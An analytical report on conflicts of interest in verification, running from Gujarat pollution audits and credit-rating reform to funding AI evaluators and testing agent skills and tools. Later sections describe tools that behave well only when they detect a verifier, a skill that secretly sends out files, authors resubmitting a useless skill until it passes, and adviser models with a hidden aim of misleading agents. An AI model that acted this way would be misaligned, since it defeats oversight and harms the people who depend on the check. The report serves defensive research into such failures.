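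The researchers measured pollution at all the factories about six months after the last audits. Factories under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

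The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and had started far above the limits. Honest audits reduced pollution only at these factories, where the regulator was most likely to act on the results. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

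### How much was due to the change in payment?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so their experiment shows that the package worked but not which rules were responsible. However, the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors. Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied.

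Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The new fee was $420 more than the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that actually doing the work cost an extra $520. An auditor who kept inventing numbers would have gained $420, while one who started doing the work would have been $100 worse off.

The evidence for the accuracy bonus is better. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules but not at the others. However, every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. The bonus was also too small to explain everything, since an auditor who moved from the bottom quarter to the top half gained $350, less than the $520. Fear of losing future work or the certificate probably made up the difference, and that fear depended on the repeated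 readings.

In the earlier notation, the lottery and the flat fee removed *f*, the extra income from a pass, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The repeated readings raised *p*, the chance of getting caught. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without the lottery, for example, auditors known for leniency would still win customers, even if engineers occasionally exposed them.

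They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years may be too short to show problems such as engineers colluding with auditors.

### The plan to assign credit ratings

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. The United States had come close to creating one in 2010, when Senator Al Franken proposed, during the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act, a board that would choose the rating agency for the first rating of each mortgage bond or similar product. The bank selling the bond would still have paid, but it could not have picked a lenient agency for that rating or threatened to take the job elsewhere.

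The Senate adopted the amendment, but the final Act replaced it with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the question first. The SEC could then create an assignment system by rule if it concluded that one was necessary or appropriate. If it did, it had to use Franken's version unless another would serve investors better.

The SEC asked for public comments in 2011. A number of letters supported Franken's model, but slightly more opposed changing the payment model at all. In January 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, published *Credit Rating Agencies*. The report lists seven models for paying rating agencies, none of which had been put into practice. Some of the models' designers saw little point in working out the details, because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to adopt them. Several designers complained that the SEC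 hadn't contacted them.

The SEC's report was due in July 2012 and came out on 18 December. According to the law firm Orrick, it set out three options: an assignment system, changes to the program that gives rival agencies access to deal data, and other ways of paying for ratings. It recommended only a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on 14 May 2013, with a panel on each option, but did not go on to adopt an assignment rule.

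The designers of the new models needed a sign of official interest before doing more work, but the SEC had only rough outlines to judge. The rating agencies had no reason to change on their own, and GAO thought that any new model would probably need an order from the SEC or Congress. Because section 939F let the SEC do nothing, opponents could prevent a change by keeping the question unresolved.

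A committee that advises the SEC on bond markets discussed the idea again in 2019 and 2020. The Structured Finance Association's *SFA FIMSAC Overview* (2020) reports that both panelists at the February meeting described pressures that hold back alternatives in the corporate and structured markets. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022), a draft bill that did not become law, would have revived Franken's board and extended it to corporate bonds.

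In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment in advance. That removed the reward for inflating a single rating, but agencies still had a reason to please banks, which chose the agency for their next deal.

### Objections to assignment

A serious objection to assigning clients by lottery is that the agency may stop trying. In the translation example, suppose an assigned verifier receives $10 per translator and a careful test costs $6. It can save the $6 by passing everyone, but half of the translators are bad, so half of its verdicts would be wrong. If a second verifier repeats a random fifth of the tests, it exposes 10% of the verdicts. Skipping the test is therefore profitable unless each exposure costs the first verifier more than $60, which is its profit on 15 future jobs. A threat to withhold 16 jobs would keep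 it honest. The repeated tests raise the average cost of a verdict by $2, to $12. Under payment by results in the earlier example, the importer paid $19.50 on average and also had to report honestly how the translation turned out.

The threat of losing jobs has to grow as bad sellers become rarer. If only 5% of translators are bad, a verifier that passes everyone is exposed 1% of the time, so it must stand to lose 150 jobs for the threat to work.

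The reply also depends on being able to repeat the test soon. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody could check a 2005 forecast of mortgage defaults until the defaults arrived. A second agency with the same view of house prices would have confirmed the first one's mistake. Having a third party assign the agencies would have removed their reason to favor banks, but not their shared assumption about house prices, which probably caused more of the losses. The Gujarat result is therefore a better guide to security scans and translation tests, which can be repeated soon, than to credit ratings.

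Another objection is that if a public board chose the rating agency, investors might treat the rating as the government's own opinion and do less checking themselves. State insurance regulators relied on any SEC-registered agency despite the SEC's warnings, which supports this worry. But they did so without a board assigning agencies, so assignment could only have made an existing problem somewhat worse.

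Somebody also has to set the fees. Verifiers cut corners if the fees are too low and will lobby to keep them if they are too high. In Gujarat the researchers set the fee by applying the regulator's standard sampling charges to an average factory and adding a small margin. That works when the jobs are similar. The cost of rating a complicated mortgage deal or testing a general-purpose agent varies much more, so a flat fee would encourage verifiers to neglect the hard cases.

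Opponents told the SEC that having a board assign ratings work would replace one set of conflicts of interest with another, because board members can have favorites too. No one has tested this for ratings, because no such board ever existed. A lottery leaves less room for favoritism than a committee does, but it also sends work to verifiers who aren't good at it.

### Who should hire the people who test AI models?

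The same argument now extends to the companies that build the most capable AI models, which mostly choose, and often pay, the outside evaluators who test their models. Several states have begun to regulate this work. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), expert bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria. The law doesn't require anyone to use them.

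Approving evaluators isn't the same as choosing them. Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under the leading proposals, developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. A state license would exclude incompetent evaluators but leave the competent ones competing to please developers, much as Moody's and S&P did. Some proposals offer even less protection. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three federal plans and calls OpenAI's the weakest on independence, because developers would retain their own auditor without a corps of government-licensed evaluators. (Fathom is a nonprofit that drafts model laws for IVOs, so it has its own plan to promote.)

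*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system much closer to Gujarat's. A law would make AI companies pay fees into a protected fund, scaled to how much testing their systems need. A fund administrator, governed separately from both the companies and the evaluators, would select, assign and pay the IVOs.

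An IVO would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, and would rotate the work or hold a competition when several bidders qualified. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The evaluator would be paid at milestones, such as finishing data collection, whatever the result. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't punish an evaluator for them.

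In some regulated industries, the company being checked pays for the check but doesn't choose who does it. American drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they don't pick the reviewers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to examine a financial firm and send the firm the bill. These examples suggest that taking away a company's choice of checker matters more than relieving it of the cost. In the United States, by contrast, public companies hire their own auditors, and a compulsory fee on companies funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects those auditors. The inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

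The plan's weakest point is probably how it checks the evaluators. An oversight body would review randomly selected evaluations, but new testing would generally need a trigger, such as an unsupported conclusion. In Gujarat, the engineers took fresh readings whether or not a report looked suspicious, which matters because a competently invented number doesn't look suspicious on paper. Kalkar and colleagues set aside a reserve for repeating evaluations, and using some of it to repeat randomly chosen ones would bring their plan closer to the evidence. Their rule against paying more for finding more failures is sensible, and it wouldn't prevent a bonus for accuracy like the one in Gujarat. Most of the institutions they describe don't exist yet, and Kalkar and colleagues mostly work for organizations that evaluate AI and might receive the money.

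In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed several sources of payment other than the audited company, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, and industry-wide levies. They thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention but recommended none of the options, because the evidence was so limited.

### Insurers as payers

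The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the damage has a good reason to find out how likely it is, and can raise the price or refuse coverage if a developer is careless.

An insurer has reason to pay for good checks only if its own losses are large enough. Suppose an insurer covers importers' $100 loss on each bad translation, and half of all translators are bad. A perfect $6 test saves the insurer $50 on average, so it tests every translator. If the policy pays at most $10 per claim, the test saves only $5, less than its price, and the insurer doesn't test. An insurer also can't lose more than its own capital, so it may test too little for disasters that could bankrupt it.

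Cyber insurance isn't an encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify customers' defenses, so insurers learned to price the risk but not to reduce it. CSIS adds that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. An insurer's incentives would do little good without the power to inspect.

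Some of the enthusiasm for insurance also comes from interested parties. Two contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the company also helps fund the nonprofit institute behind the paper. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the paper's refusal to recommend a model counts in its favor.

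### When thousands of agents use the same tool

Paying a third party to check one $40 translator makes little sense, but it makes much more sense for a tool or dataset that thousands of agents use every day. Suppose 5,000 agents each call a tool 20 times a day, which is 3 million calls a month. The owner releases a new version monthly, and a thorough security test costs $3,000. Repeating a random fifth of these tests raises the average cost to $3,600 a month, or about an eighth of a cent per call. No single agent would pay that much, but the agents could easily split the cost.

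A mistake also does more harm because it reaches every user at once. If a flaw cost each of the 5,000 users $50, the total loss would be $250,000. The monthly test would be worth its cost if it had more than a 1.4% chance of preventing that loss.

Software is easier to recheck than a factory's emissions in one respect, because a second verifier can test exactly the same version. A tool that runs on its owner's server is harder to recheck, because the owner can change it after the test or make it behave well whenever it detects the verifier. Factories in Gujarat could similarly switch on their filters for an audit, since they knew the date in advance. Surprise tests from ordinary-looking accounts would help. Datasets need more frequent checks, because some, such as price feeds, can be out of date within a day.

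A levy on agents' payments could fund the work, and the facilitators that settle x402 payments could collect it. The table shows how much a 1% levy would raise, based on the earlier estimates of payments on Base, and how many tools that would cover at $3,600 a month.

| Payments subject to the levy | Value per year | 1% raises | Tools tested all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected payers buying from a service in Coinbase's catalogue | $245,000 | $2,400 | 0 |
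| All payments, at the summer 2026 rate | $7.8 million | $78,000 | 1 |
| Everything not provably fictitious up to June 2026 | $26 million | $263,000 | 6 |
| A hypothetical $1 billion of agent purchases | $1 billion | $10 million | 231 |

Brundage and colleagues write that even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. They have the revenues of the big AI companies in mind, and for those they may well be right. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, spends £66 million a year, which is small next to the income of the largest developers. To raise that much from a 1% levy on agents' payments, those payments would have to total more than a hundred times the entire recorded value of x402 trade on Base, including fake payments.

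A flat levy of a tenth of a cent per payment would raise about $142,000 a year at the summer rate, but it would take 10% of a typical one-cent purchase. It would probably raise less than that because it would also discourage fake payments, as the dominant facilitator's charge seems to have done in January 2026. Unless every facilitator collected the levy, honest sellers could also avoid it by moving to one that didn't.

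For now, the money would have to come from companies with other income, such as registries, card networks or the firms that build the agents. A fund would also have to decide whether to test less popular tools. Testing a tool with 30,000 calls a month costs as much as testing one with 3 million. For the less popular tool, that is 12 cents per call, more than most agents pay to use it. If the fund tests only popular tools, new ones will struggle to become popular, but if it tests every tool, users of the popular ones will pay for testing the rest.

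## How reliable are the checks that agents can consult today?

A common fund for testing tools would be worth its levy only if the tests worked. In 2026 researchers measured several kinds of check that agents can already consult or may soon encounter, including feedback in public registries, security scanners for skills, and tests of whether a skill helps. All of them make many mistakes. Most of the mistakes have little to do with who pays, because nobody was buying the verdicts. But payment would make several of these mistakes worse, and a dishonest check is hard to spot when honest ones are often wrong.

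### Feedback that costs a fraction of a cent

Xiong and colleagues collected every feedback record in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 in all. To find coordinated reviewers, they identified the wallet that first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a first funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
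| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder is evidence that reviewers are linked, but not proof, because strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange can also share one. But the largest flagged groups also gave the same scores with the same tags to long lists of agents, which unrelated customers are unlikely to do. On BNB Smart Chain, only 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 records, so the feedback there would be weak evidence even if none of them were linked.

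Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, records flagged as coordinated raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think much of the coordinated feedback came from software filling the registry with records.

Honest feedback would also be hard to use, because reviewers record different things as the score. Some post a percentage, some a yes or no, and some the agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, the median score under the tag "review" was 4, yet a quarter of the scores were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were probably marking out of 5 and others out of 100, which would make an average of those scores meaningless.

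The registry's summary function returns a plain average, which a few records can change a lot. For tags that work like ratings out of 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Faking that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, 259 times less than the 70 cents in payments that the median agent there had received.

The owners of the rated agents stand to gain from this feedback. The registry can stop an owner from reviewing its own agent only if it recognises the owner's wallet. Verifiers' fees play no part, because the registry charges nothing for a verdict and computes no official score. A company that sold scores computed from this feedback would start with the same bad data whether sellers or buyers paid it.

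### Can the feedback be repaired?

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the people behind ERC-8004 and recommend six changes:

- One standard test of whether a registered agent is live, so that directories can hide the placeholders.
- A fixed unit and range for each tag.
- A median or trimmed average in place of the plain one, with a limit on each reviewer's weight. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
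- A reference in every record to a payment or task that someone can check. At least 98.7% of records on each chain have none.
- A cost that rises with a reviewer's influence, such as a stake that a false reviewer loses.
- A default filter that counts wallets with one funder as one reviewer.

The last change matters most, because some of the others depend on it. A median resists manipulation only while fewer than half of the records are false. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, more than 90% of the records came from flagged reviewers, so a median would mostly reflect their opinion. Payment references have a similar weakness, because many x402 payments on Base went from an operator to itself.

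Ramji and colleagues derive ratings from other buyers' payments instead of reviews. In their simulations, pushing a seller up one buyer's list cost about 20% of what that buyer had spent, against 0.9% under a simpler rule. The average buyer in their data had spent about $37, so pushing a seller up that buyer's list would cost roughly $7.50. However, they judged the ratings by how well they predicted which seller a buyer would pay next, which doesn't show that the seller is good, because many buyers can pay a bad seller.

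*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a way to limit losses. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. Ten thousand fake identities can't raise the total that honest buyers might lose, because the fakes share whatever trust honest agents have extended to them. But approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, several times the typical one-cent purchase. The scheme also starts from a group of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new seller gets its first link from one of them by paying a fee. If that agent keeps the fee, it has the rated-party-pays conflict, because it earns more by admitting more sellers.

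### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

ClawHub is the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared the results of three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May. VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about seventy antivirus engines. A static analysis tool searches the code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses an AI model to read the instructions and judge what powers they would give an agent.

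VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, the static tool 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged at least once, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal and the static tool both flagged 586 skills. If they had flagged skills at random at those rates, they would both have flagged about 340.

The scanners disagree largely because they look at different things. ClawHub's own automated review, which also considers where a skill came from, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of these and SkillSpector only 7%. Of the 25,504 skills that the review classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. SkillSpector gave the highest possible risk score to one skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files, while the review cleared it. Both results make sense, because the skill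 does handle private data and this is disclosed to the user.

Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several scanners, and they deny that disagreement among the scanners reflects faults in any of them. Some of the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and the others for NVIDIA, so both groups would welcome that conclusion. Their data can't confirm it, because the final verdicts came from an AI model and the released data has no human labels, as they acknowledge.

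### Which scanner is right?

Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the same registry, ClawHub, in *After the Party*. (This is not the Xiong who wrote the feedback study.) Two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and decided that 69 needed a human review. The best of ClawHub's three scanners caught about 61% of such skills and the worst about 22%. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and rates for the whole registry may differ. User feedback rarely makes up for what the scanners miss, since 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

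Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three ready-made scanners on *MaliciousSkillBench*, their collection of 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones. Two scanners rarely flagged harmless skills but caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones, while the third was more sensitive but raised many false alarms. The researchers also trained their own detectors. On skills from unfamiliar sources, the strongest caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. In a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, that detector would catch about 96 malicious skills and raise about 6,180 false alarms, so a flagged skill would have only a 1.5% chance of being malicious. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would reject most harmless ones, and users who learned to ignore the flags would get no protection from them.

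False alarms seem to be common. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills in March from three marketplaces and the code-sharing site GitHub. The marketplaces' scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. The researchers then took 2,887 skills that both a Cisco scanner and their own AI model had flagged, and compared each with the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

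That figure is probably too reassuring. The comparison read only a few hundred lines of each project, and an attacker can put a bad skill inside an otherwise respectable project. Two people inspected 18 of the projects and found them all harmless, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the projects could still be bad. The comparison cost about one cent per skill, or about $2,300 for the whole collection, so marketplaces could afford something similar.

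*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner raised as many as 33 alerts on a single harmless skill, and that false alarms remained a burden even with a small AI model added to the scanner.

Payment doesn't explain these errors either. The marketplaces scan skills automatically, so a skill's author can't choose a lenient scanner or reward one. A scanner maker's interest is more likely to show in the tests it publishes. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports scores above 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) for what appears to be the same team's scanner, on test skills released with the paper. Wang and colleagues' collection includes many of the same skills, and none of the ready-made scanners did well on it. But the collection also draws on ten other sources, so the gap between the results doesn't show that anyone cheated. The detectors that Wang and colleagues trained scored up to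 0.93 on skills like those in their training data, but no more than 0.67 on skills from unfamiliar sources. A company that wants people to adopt its scanner has an obvious reason to publish scores on familiar kinds of skills.

### What disagreement is worth to a seller

On Skills.sh, another marketplace, five tools examined the same 27,111 skills, including two tools that Holzbauer and colleagues ran themselves. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Sellers of 99.6% of the flagged skills could therefore have found at least one clean report to show.

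In the earlier shopping calculation, honest scores scattered around one true value, but here a seller doesn't need luck to get a good result, because the scanners check for different things. A seller whose skill secretly sends out private files could show buyers a clean VirusTotal result, and the result would be accurate for what VirusTotal checks. The payment model doesn't cause the scanners to disagree, but it determines whether sellers can exploit the disagreement. They can't if the marketplace runs every scanner and displays the results, but they can under ERC-8126, where the owner picks the scanner and an unfavourable score need never appear.

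Even if every result is public, someone still has to decide what counts as a fail. On ClawHub, blocking every skill with at least one flag would remove 52.8% of the registry. Requiring two flags would remove 9.6%, and requiring all three would remove 0.7%. A marketplace that earns more from a longer catalogue has a reason to require all three flags, or to choose scanners that rarely flag anything.

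The three scanners that Skills.sh uses flagged between 4% and 14% of its skills, while the two on ClawHub in March flagged 36% and 42%. Some of that gap comes from differences in the skills, but the gap was much smaller when Holzbauer and colleagues used their own AI model, which flagged 27% on Skills.sh and 39% on ClawHub. There is no evidence that Skills.sh chose its scanners because they were lenient.

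### Graders of finished work

Agents will also rely on verifiers that judge completed jobs, like the evaluators in ERC-8183. Nobody has published error rates for these verifiers. The closest evidence comes from the automatic graders that AI researchers use to score agents on standard tasks.

*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of several such graders. In one set of 82 tasks, 27 graders accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In another set, a single AI model judged 500 tasks and changed its verdict on 72 of them when given identical input again. It also rejected a correct answer on 47 tasks because the wording was different. The auditors were looking for inputs that would fool the graders, so everyday error rates should be lower.

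Nobody pays a benchmark's grader for a pass, so payment doesn't cause these errors. The errors would matter a great deal if the worker chose the evaluator, because a worker whose job failed could ask the same evaluator again.

### Submitting a useless skill until it passes

Some registries now run an agent with and without a skill to test whether it helps. An author whose skill fails can edit a few words and resubmit. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated repeatedly submitting a useless skill to a test that passes it only about 2.7% of the time. The chance that it had passed at least once was 12.7% after five submissions and 42.4% after 20. Their own method cut the chance after 20 submissions to 2.4%.

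1. *Hidden test variants.* The registry publishes a fingerprint of the skill, so the author can't change it unnoticed. The examiner then commits to a secret number and to the rules of the exam. Later a public service releases a random number that nobody could have known in advance, and the two numbers together generate the tasks. The author can't write the skill to fit the tasks, and the examiner can't pick convenient ones.

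2. *A betting test.* The agent attempts each task with and without the skill. In a simple version of the test, the examiner starts with $1 of play money and bets a quarter of it each time that the skill will help. The money grows by a quarter if the agent passes only with the skill, shrinks by a quarter if it passes only without it, and otherwise stays the same. If the skill is useless, the bets are fair, and fair bets turn $1 into $20 at most one time in 20. So an examiner who passes skills at $20 makes at most a 5% error, however often it checks the total. An ordinary significance test that the examiner repeated after every task passed up to 34.5% of useless skills. A second bet, against the skill, ends hopeless exams early.

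3. *A shrinking allowance.* The examiner divides the 5% among all the attempts an author might ever make, so that each new attempt has to produce stronger evidence.

| Attempt | Allowed chance of a false pass | Play money needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2% | $46 |
| 2nd | 0.72% | $139 |
| 3rd | 0.38% | $265 |
| 20th | 0.018% | about $5,500 |

4. *A record that anyone can recompute.* The registry publishes the rules, the numbers and the transcripts of both sets of runs. Checking the decision for a 600-task exam takes a laptop a twentieth of a second.

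This protection requires little extra testing from honest authors. A typical helpful skill needs about 49 tasks to pass at the full 5% allowance, and about 14 more under the shrinking allowance. A second attempt needs about 18 more tasks than a first, and a twentieth about 79 more than a first. Chettupalli and Dingari also limit the share of useless skills among those the registry admits. Once a registry has run about 50 exams, that limit is nearly always the stricter one, so the protection against resubmission adds almost no tasks.

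They also ran the exam on real models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The helpful skills they had written passed, as did three skills that other people had published. A useless skill failed five times in a row as its author resubmitted it. Three published maths skills made the models worse at questions written at Google DeepMind, and all three failed the exam. The ten exams in that study cost $6.58 in total, so price needn't prevent a registry from testing properly.

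Public benchmarks collect too little evidence to decide which skills to pass. One of the best has 18 paired results per skill, while a typical helpful skill needs 56 to pass, or 135 with the registry-wide limit. The method would pass about 2 of the benchmark's 87 skills. A one-off analysis of the finished benchmark supports 21, but a registry can't wait until every skill has arrived before deciding.

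A verifier could halve its runs by comparing an agent using the skill with old results obtained without it. This shortcut is especially dangerous because if the AI model has improved in the meantime, the skill gets credit for the improvement. In the simulations, every test, including the betting test, passed a useless skill at least 65% of the time under those conditions. Payment would make this problem worse, because a verifier on a flat fee keeps the money it saves, and a seller who pays for the verdict has no reason to complain.

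### Where the exam can still fail

The four steps limit much of the discretion that a conflicted examiner could abuse. The examiner can't choose the tasks, stop at a lucky moment or drop a bad exam without leaving a trace. But an examiner that leaks the secret number to an author defeats the hidden variants, and the published record may not show the leak. If the author pays the examiner, a leak is the obvious favour to pay for. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest dividing the secret among several independent examiners, or keeping it inside secure hardware until the exam starts, but they haven't analysed how well either would work.

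The allowance shrinks only if the registry knows that two submissions come from the same author. An author who returns under a new name starts again at 2.2%, so the registry needs identity checks or a deposit. The record also can't prove that the named AI model produced the transcripts. And because the registry chooses the kind of task, a registry that depended on authors' fees could choose tasks that suited those authors.

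A pass means only that the text raised the agent's success rate on the exam's tasks. The exam passed one skill that was meant to be useless, a page of general advice on news writing, apparently because it led both models to use newspaper style. A pass also doesn't mean that a skill is safe. Chettupalli and Dingari ran a security scan on 87 skills, and the risk it found was unrelated to how much a skill helped.

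### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to compare the accuracy of agent verifiers by who pays them. There is also little evidence on audits of AI companies, which philanthropy and the companies themselves now fund, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The measurements above also don't cover the services that charge. ERC-8004's Validation Registry isn't in service, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held too little data. No outside party seems to have tested any commercial trust score, including Experian's. No one has traced how much money buyers have lost by relying on a wrong verdict.

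To test whether verifiers favor the sellers who pay them, researchers could send skills with known faults to one verifier, ordering half of the checks as sellers and half as buyers. Using a single verifier matters because scanners already differ widely for technical reasons, so comparing a seller-paid scanner with a buyer-paid one would reveal little. The design draws on the pollution study in Gujarat, where some of the same audit firms worked under both sets of rules. If the verifier wrongly passed 20% of bad skills for buyers and 30% for sellers, the researchers would need about 290 bad skills in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found 69 bad skills in 180, so at that rate the researchers would have to label about 1,500 skills by hand. At 20 minutes per skill, this would take each reviewer 500 hours.

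## Can an AI agent tell that a verifier has a conflict of interest?

Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest, and American rating agencies already have to disclose most of theirs. But disclosure works only if readers discount what a conflicted source tells them. When an AI agent chooses the translator, the reader is a language model, and researchers have begun to test how well models discount such claims.

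Even an agent that knows the seller paid for a check may not know how much to discount the verdict. Suppose half of all translators are good, and a verifier passes every good one and, when the seller pays, 30% of the bad ones. A translator who passes then has a 77% chance of being good, and the importer gains $23 on average by buying. If the verifier passed 80% of the bad ones, the chance would be 56% and the importer would lose $11 on average. The label "the seller paid for this check" is the same in both cases. An agent that ignores it loses money in the second case, while an agent that rejects every seller-paid verdict gives up an average of $23 a purchase in the first.

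### Discounting advice in the laboratory and on YouTube

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment from psychology in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player then sees the first player's estimate, either as deliberate advice or by secretly observing it. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their own estimates further towards the other player's when they had observed it secretly, and so knew it wasn't meant to influence them.

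In one test by Wu and colleagues, somebody recommends an option in finance, real estate or medicine. The recommender can be anyone from a stranger to a lover and earns between nothing and $1,000 for it. The researchers compared the models' answers with a formula for how much a rational listener should believe. The formula assumes that speakers give the listener's interests a weight λ, between 0 and 1, and their own interests a weight of 1 − λ. Suppose a bad product costs the listener $30 and earns the speaker $10. A salesman with a λ of 0.2 comes out ahead by recommending it (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2), but a friend with a λ of 0.8 doesn't (0.8 × −30 + 0.2 × 10 = −22). The friend's recommendation is therefore much stronger evidence that a product is good than the salesman's.

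The four large models that answer without extended reasoning followed the formula closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, and matched people's answers even better. The three reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's answers correlated with the formula at 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but at −0.14 when it was advising a user, a role closer to a shopping agent's.

The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Wu and colleagues asked three models, in separate conversations, how good the product was, how much the deal benefited the channel and how far viewers could trust the channel. If the models discounted motives, their answers to the first question should have been predictable from their answers to the other two, but the correlations were only between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to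 consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, a statistically significant improvement in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The models also did better on short segments than on long ones.

These low correlations don't quite show that the models were gullible. Every segment was an advertisement, so the test measured whether a model could judge how self-interested each one was, not whether it could tell paid content from unpaid. A model might also reasonably have judged the product by its description. But an agent will face much the same problem when it reads a verifier's report, which will mention the payment once among pages of technical findings.

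### Do newer models do better?

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and revised in October) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had to find the best of four online listings without falling for a scam, choose the code change that fixed a security hole, or reach a safe download among websites that spread viruses. Working alone, each model solved 67% to 74% of the tasks.

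A second model then offered suggestions. The agents' success rate fell by 41 percentage points on average when that model's hidden aim was to mislead, and rose by 20 points, to 91%, when its aim was to help.

The agents could recognise the bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to score the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognising bad information and rejecting it, based on more than a million trials with six models. The models reliably spotted fabricated statistics when given a single source, but when combining several sources they still endorsed the one with the fabrication, even after flagging it in their reasoning.

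Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. Warning the agents that suggestions might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points, and splitting the decision into steps recovered 36. In the second remedy, one model call works out which action the adviser wants, another scores that action without seeing the advice, and a third picks an action as if there were no adviser. Ordinary code then updates a trust level for the adviser and compares it with the agent's own success rate.

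Under their formula, one good suggestion with a score of *v* raises trust from 0.5 to 0.5 + *v*²/4. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would therefore follow a new adviser only if the suggestion scored above about 0.89. This helps explain why the agents lost 17 points under the procedure when the advice was honest.

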